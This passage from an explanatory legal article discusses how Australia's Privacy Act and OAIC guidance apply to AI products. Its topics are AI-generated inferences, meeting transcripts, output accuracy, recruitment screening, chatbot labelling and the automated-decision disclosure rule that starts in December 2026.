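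A summary is easier to defend than an inference, because if the file note only repeats what the customer wrote, the retailer can argue that the information came from her. The OAIC doesn't draw this distinction, but doing so would make the rule much more workable.

#### Consent and deletion

If an AI product generates sensitive information about a person, the organisation usually needs that person's consent. The OAIC requires consent to be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and given by someone with the capacity to consent. For example, a customer who mentions her hip surgery when asking for a later delivery date may not expect an AI assistant to create a permanent note about her health. The simplest solution is to instruct the assistant to leave health details out of its notes.

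The OAIC says an organisation must destroy or de-identify AI-generated information that APP 3 does not allow it to collect. The guidance doesn't explain where this duty comes from. APP 4 contains a similar duty for information an organisation receives without asking for it, and APP 11 requires reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information an organisation no longer needs. APP 4 seems to fit the Bunbury case, because the training company asked for fiction and received facts about real people. If a company did ask for the information, deleting it limits the harm but doesn't make the collection lawful.

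### Meeting minutes

Virtual meeting platforms can record meetings and use AI to produce transcripts or minutes. The person who switches this on doesn't know what people will say, so it is hard to decide in advance whether the information is necessary. The OAIC tells organisations to consider the content of the meeting and to destroy or de-identify anything they don't reasonably need, such as a personal conversation or confidential client information. If two colleagues talk about a divorce while they wait for others to join, someone has to remove that conversation from both the transcript and the minutes.

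The 2026 guidelines partly explain this result. The OAIC lists what people tell an AI chatbot or agent on a company's website as solicited information, along with AI transcripts of business meetings where the information relates to the meeting's subject. A conversation about a divorce is unrelated to a meeting on delivery times, so the duty to delete unsolicited information could apply.

The organisation also needs consent if the tool collects sensitive information. Because such information can come up unexpectedly in a meeting, the OAIC recommends seeking consent as best practice. It accepts that an organisation may sometimes do this by announcing the tool at the start and letting people object, subject to the usual conditions for an opt-out.

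In its 2026 guidelines, the OAIC repeats that silence is generally not consent. A junior contractor may hesitate to object once a senior manager has started recording. Asking each participant to agree is safer when a meeting is likely to involve health or other sensitive matters.

Even if every participant agrees, their consent doesn't cover people who aren't there. If a participant mentions that an absent client is having chemotherapy, the transcript contains the client's health information, and consent has to come from the client. The OAIC's example addresses only participants' consent. Unless an exception applies, the host would need to pause the recording or delete that part afterwards.

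### Keeping the output accurate

APP 10 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate when they collect, use or disclose it, and that it is relevant when they use or disclose it. Because only reasonable steps are required, a single hallucination is not automatically a breach. The OAIC expects more from an organisation when the information is sensitive or an error could seriously harm someone. A false statement in a child protection report, for example, matters much more than a wrong guess about a customer's taste in furniture.

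Part of the OAIC's explanation of AI errors is now out of date. In 2024 it said that a language model without protective measures would generally count two or three b's in "banana". It attributed this to the way models divide text into pieces and to training data full of questions about the word's other letters. The example came from a talk in February 2024, and leading models now handle such questions easily. They are also much better at unfamiliar tasks, another weakness the OAIC mentioned.

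Better models still make errors that matter under APP 10. However well a model reasons, it can't determine from an email about a sofa whether the customer lives alone, and it will repeat an old address if the file is out of date. Mistakes like the understated hardship summary in Le's CarCover example are harder to notice than a miscounted letter, because the summary reads well and only someone who knows the original can see the error.

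#### Labels and human checks

The OAIC recommends testing a product for its intended purpose, checking the quality of the input data, and monitoring the results. It also wants records to show when information is an AI system's probabilistic assessment, and which data and system produced it. For example, if a retailer's AI assistant estimates from an email that a 34-year-old customer is over 65, a file that lists the customer as "elderly" is inaccurate, but a file that records this as the assistant's estimate from that email is accurate even though the estimate is wrong.

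In low-risk situations, the OAIC accepts that such guesses need not be completely accurate, as long as the organisation's processes allow for mistakes. A label identifying the information as a guess helps only while it stays attached. If an employee copies "over 65" into a delivery booking without the label, anyone reading the booking could take the guess as fact.

The OAIC also says a human should be responsible for verifying personal information from an AI product and should be able to overturn decisions. An employee can verify a summary by comparing it with the original email. An inference such as "unlikely to pay on time" is harder to verify because there may be nothing to compare it with. The reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the prediction but can't confirm that it is true.

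#### Screening job applicants

In the recruitment example, an employer wants to use AI to find candidates, analyse applications or carry out assessments. Because these systems can produce biased or inaccurate results, the OAIC first tells the employer to consider whether AI is necessary and the best option. If the employer goes ahead, it must assess how the vendor trained the product, have trained staff oversee it, and check the output periodically for bias and other errors.

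The way staff carry out these checks affects which errors they can find. Suppose 400 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the product ranks highest. The recruiter may notice a weak candidate with an inflated score, but will not see a strong candidate in 300th place. To find that kind of error, the employer has to read a sample of the rejected applications too.

APP 3 limits how much personal information the product may generate. In its 2026 guidelines, the OAIC says that collecting information about all applicants may not be reasonably necessary if the employer needs it only for shortlisted applicants. If generating counts as collecting, an employer that has the product write a personality profile of each of its 400 applicants could breach APP 3 even if every profile is accurate.

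The OAIC warns that testing, labels and human review may not always amount to reasonable steps, because AI can be unreliable and its output can seriously affect people's rights. It tells organisations to consider whether they can comply with APP 10 at all, but doesn't name a use for which these measures would fall short. An employer that can't find out why the product rejects good candidates may have to leave the ranking to people and use the product only to schedule interviews.

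## Telling people that AI is used

A company may be allowed to collect personal information and still break the law by not telling people about it. In February 2026, the tribunal that allowed Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces without consent also upheld findings that the company had breached APP 1 and APP 5, according to Rychkova and Kallenbach's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* (2026), a note for the law firm MinterEllison. Bunnings had left required information out of its privacy policy and had not notified shoppers as required.

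APP 1 governs the privacy policy, a standing document about how an organisation handles personal information. APP 5 governs the collection notice, which people should get when the organisation collects their information or as soon as practicable afterwards. Neither principle mentions AI, but the OAIC's guidance applies both to AI products and adds advice on labelling chatbots and explaining decisions.

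### The policy and the notice

A privacy policy has to cover, among other things, the kinds of personal information an organisation collects, how it collects them, what it uses them for and whether it is likely to send them overseas. The OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 open and transparent management of personal information* says organisations must keep the policy up to date and take reasonable steps to make it available free of charge, usually on their website.

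Buying an AI product can make several parts of a privacy policy inaccurate. If the furniture retailer's assistant writes notes about customers and runs on servers in the United States, the retailer has a new way of collecting information and probably a new overseas recipient. It would have to update its policy for these changes even without the OAIC's AI guidance. The OAIC also wants the policy to contain clear information about the use of AI, but supplies no wording. "We may use AI to improve our services" is too vague to help customers, since it would be true of almost any company. The retailer should name the tasks it uses AI for, such as drafting replies or recommending credit decisions.

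The collection notice should be more specific. The OAIC asks organisations to include in it any AI-related purpose for collecting the information, any use of AI to generate personal information, and any disclosure connected with an AI system. If the developer can access personal information processed through the product, that access is a disclosure. The retailer therefore has to read the vendor's terms before finishing the notice.

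These rules are harder to apply to information that AI generates. The OAIC treats every file note as a new collection, so APP 5 applies to each one. But APP 5 requires only reasonable steps, so the retailer probably doesn't need to email the customer each time if one notice mentions the notes in advance. It is less clear what the retailer should do if it starts predicting which existing customers will pay late. The notice those customers received when they bought a sofa, perhaps years ago, didn't mention predictions, and few of them will see a change to the policy on the website. The retailer would do better to write to them before it starts, particularly as the OAIC usually considers secret collection unfair.

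### Labelling a chatbot

The OAIC says organisations should clearly identify public chatbots as AI. No privacy principle explicitly requires this. The OAIC derives it from the transparency duties and from the requirement in APP 3 that collection be lawful and fair, since deception can make a collection unfair. The argument is strong for a chatbot that is called Sophie, has a photograph of a smiling woman, and asks customers for their address and date of birth. It is weaker for one that gives out opening hours and keeps no personal information, because APP 3 then doesn't apply. But a label takes one line of text, and organisations can't stop customers from typing in personal details, so they have little reason to leave it out.

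The following notice is an example for the furniture retailer, not OAIC wording. It would appear above the text box, before the customer types anything.

> You are chatting with an AI assistant, not a person. We collect what you type so that we can answer your questions and manage your order. The assistant also writes a short summary of the chat, which we keep with your order. The company that supplies the assistant can read your messages to fix faults, and stores them in the United States. It does not use them to train AI. Please leave out health details and other sensitive information. If you would rather deal with a person, you can call our store. Our privacy policy explains how to see or correct your information and how to complain.

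Every statement in the notice has to be true of the product. If the vendor changes its terms to allow training, the retailer has to opt out or rewrite the notice, but rewriting it wouldn't by itself make the training lawful under APP 6. Some customers will include health details even when asked not to, so the assistant still needs an instruction to keep those details out of the summary.

### Explaining a decision

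The guidance is inconsistent about how strongly it requires explanations. In its discussion of transparency, the OAIC says organisations "must ensure" that AI output, including any decision made using AI, can be explained to the people affected. In an example covering insurance claims, home loans and financial advice, it calls being able to give the client a meaningful explanation "a matter of best practice", but in the next paragraph it calls a sufficient explanation "critical".

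The "must" is hard to trace to a numbered principle. APP 1 requires an organisation to be open about how it manages personal information, but not to give a customer reasons for a particular decision. APP 10 better supports a narrower duty. The OAIC says an organisation must understand how a product produces its outputs so that it can ensure the decision is accurate. A lender that doesn't know why a product scores applicants as it does would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. Under the Privacy Act, then, it is probably the case that the lender has to understand the product well enough to check it, and that explaining the result to the customer is best practice. Other rules may go further. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the full text of its May issues paper, notes that an insurance industry code lets customers see information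 an insurer relied on in handling their claim.

The OAIC concedes that even developers may be unable to explain fully how a system generated an output, so full understanding may be impossible. A literal reading of the "must" would then rule out using large language models even to draft emails, which the OAIC plainly doesn't intend.

A deployer can explain a decision without explaining the whole model. If the retailer refuses a customer store credit, it can tell her what information it gave the product, what the product recommended, why an employee agreed, and how she can correct a mistake. It can also test the product by changing one fact in an application, such as the postcode, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The OAIC suggests using tools that can explain their own outputs, but the reasons a chatbot gives for a recommendation are also generated text and may not describe what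 produced it.

If the retailer still can't explain the product's behaviour, it should keep the product out of the decision itself. It could use the product to gather the documents for a credit application and have an employee make the decision using written criteria.

### The disclosure rule from 10 December 2026

Part of this advice becomes a specific legal duty on 10 December 2026, when APPs 1.7 to 1.9 take effect. An organisation must then describe certain decisions in its privacy policy if all three of these conditions hold:

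1. It has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person to do this.

The policy must list the kinds of personal information such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially and directly contribute to. For a company that recruits with AI, HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* suggests explaining that the software uses applicants' qualifications, employment history and interview responses to assess and shortlist them. If the retailer's credit product automatically refuses everyone below a certain score and makes a recommendation about everyone else, the policy must mention both kinds of decision.

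The rule can apply to programs that don't use AI. The OAIC gives the example of an Excel formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The rule covers the formula if the score is a key factor when staff decide which call to take first. A formula that only calculates a caller's age from her date of birth is not covered, because it does not contribute enough to the decision.

The rule covers decisions that benefit or harm people, as well as refusals and failures to decide. The Act's examples concern statutory benefits, contractual rights and access to significant services. Pricing is harder to classify. In May the OAIC asked about a fictional online shop that charged a customer in central Sydney $100 for a book and his friend in a country town $35. HopgoodGanim Lawyers say the rule may cover personalised prices for significant goods or services, but a book is probably not significant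 enough.

The organisation that arranged for the program to make or assist the decision is responsible. This is usually the business that bought the product, while a vendor that only hosts it for others may just be operating it. The buyer therefore needs to know enough about the product to describe its role, although the policy can leave out commercially confidential details. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the rule applies to decisions made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

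The rule doesn't require a bank, for example, to tell a customer that a program helped refuse her loan, and it gives her no right to ask how the program worked or to challenge the result. She would have to read the bank's privacy policy, where she might learn only that the bank uses programs for loan decisions and what kinds of information they use. The OAIC still thinks organisations should word these disclosures so that people can contest decisions. The information could help her if another law, such as anti-discrimination law, gives her grounds for a complaint.

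Western Australia has had a stronger rule since 1 July 2026, mainly for the state's public bodies. A body that uses automation and personal information to make a significant decision about someone must notify them, explain on request how it used the automation, and let them request human intervention. In the OAIC's research, 89% of Australians said they should have the right to know when their information is used in automated decisions that could affect them. The Western Australian rule comes much closer to meeting that expectation than a general statement in a privacy policy does.

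### When an employee has the final say

Many organisations use AI to recommend decisions and leave the final choice to staff. In its May paper, the OAIC described a fictional agency that decides whether elderly people can get aged-care support. Its staff use a chatbot called GPTea to summarise profiles and recommend whether each applicant is eligible. An employee always makes the final decision, based on the recommendation. The OAIC asked whether the agency's use of the chatbot was substantially and directly related to its decisions, but did not answer the question. It suggested considering how much staff rely on the output, how able and likely they are to override it, and how closely the chatbot is built into their work.

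The OAIC published its final resources on 30 September 2026. Drawing on that month's fact sheet, HopgoodGanim Lawyers say that the rule may still cover a decision when a person is involved. They say it also matters how much the person relies on the AI, whether they can override it and how it is integrated into the process. In the firm's example, the rule may apply when an employer uses AI to assess performance and recommend annual bonuses, even if a manager approves the final amounts.

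On that approach, the aged-care agency should disclose its use of the chatbot, because its staff base their decisions on the recommendation. The agency would have a better argument for not disclosing it if the chatbot only summarised profiles. HopgoodGanim Lawyers say summarising a document will not generally trigger the rule unless the output is used to make or substantially inform a significant decision. But an employee who refuses support after reading only the summary has relied on it heavily. The agency could count how often staff depart from the chatbot's recommendations. If they almost never do, human approval may be a formality, or the chatbot may usually be right.

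The OAIC also mentions an employer that permits or directs staff to use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments, which then determine promotions. It gives this as an example of arranging for a program to make or assist a decision, so an employer may be responsible for a tool it merely allows. If an employer bans the tool and its managers use it anyway, the employer can reasonably argue that it did not arrange for its use. How managers use the tool also matters. Correcting an assessment's grammar is unlikely to be a key factor in a promotion, but if a manager types in three bullet points and accepts whatever rating the tool returns, the tool's contribution is probably substantial.

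Private employers may also not have to tell current staff that AI is used to decide promotions and bonuses, because the employee records exemption could put those decisions outside the Australian Privacy Principles. The exemption doesn't cover government agencies, or companies that use software to rank job applicants.

### The first penalties

A defective privacy policy can now cost an organisation money even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. Since the amendments of late 2024, the OAIC has been able to issue compliance notices, which require an organisation to fix a breach, and infringement notices, which require it to pay a penalty without a court case. Rychkova and Kallenbach put the penalties for a non-compliant policy at up to $66,000. From 10 December, leaving out required information about automated decisions will carry the same risk.

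The OAIC began its first compliance sweep in January 2026, reviewing the privacy policies of about 60 businesses that collect information in person. The businesses came from six sectors: rental and property, pharmacies, licensed venues, car rental, car dealerships, and pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers. The Privacy Commissioner said the sweep found non-compliance in a significant proportion of those reviewed, according to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026).

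On 3 December 2026 the OAIC announced its first infringement and compliance notices. *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (Crotty, 2026), an article for property investors, links the notices to the sweep. A common fault was explaining poorly how the business collected information in person, which is different from hiding the use of AI. The notices could not have enforced the automated-decision rule, because it had not yet started.

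That rule will be harder to police than the older requirements. Anyone can see that a policy lacks a paragraph about complaints, but a policy may leave out automated decisions because the company makes none. The OAIC had this difficulty in October 2025, when it reviewed 23 government agencies that had legal authority to use automated decision-making. Only 17% disclosed using it in the information they publish under freedom of information law. Another 9% were probably using it without disclosing it there, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it.

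The OAIC will also have to apply the rule to its own work. According to the APS AI Tracker, the OAIC disclosed in its October 2026 statement that it uses AI in regulatory and case management, including for summaries. The OAIC also says it does not use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions, but that leaves open whether AI contributes to them. If an officer relies on an AI summary to decide how to handle a privacy complaint, the OAIC may need to disclose this in its privacy policy.
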